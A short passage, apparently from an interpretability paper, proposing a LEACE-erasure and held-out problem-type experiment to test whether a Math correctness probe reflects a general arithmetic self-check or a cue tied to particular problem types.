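The last two rows differ only in the effect of variety, and even sixteen problem types might share a cue. A second way to separate them is to use LEACE to erase the correctness signal learned from TriviaQA, retrain the Math probe on some problem types, and test it on others. If the original Math probe relied on a cue tied to particular problem types, the retrained probe should fail on the new types. If the model has a general check on its arithmetic, the retrained probe should still work on them.
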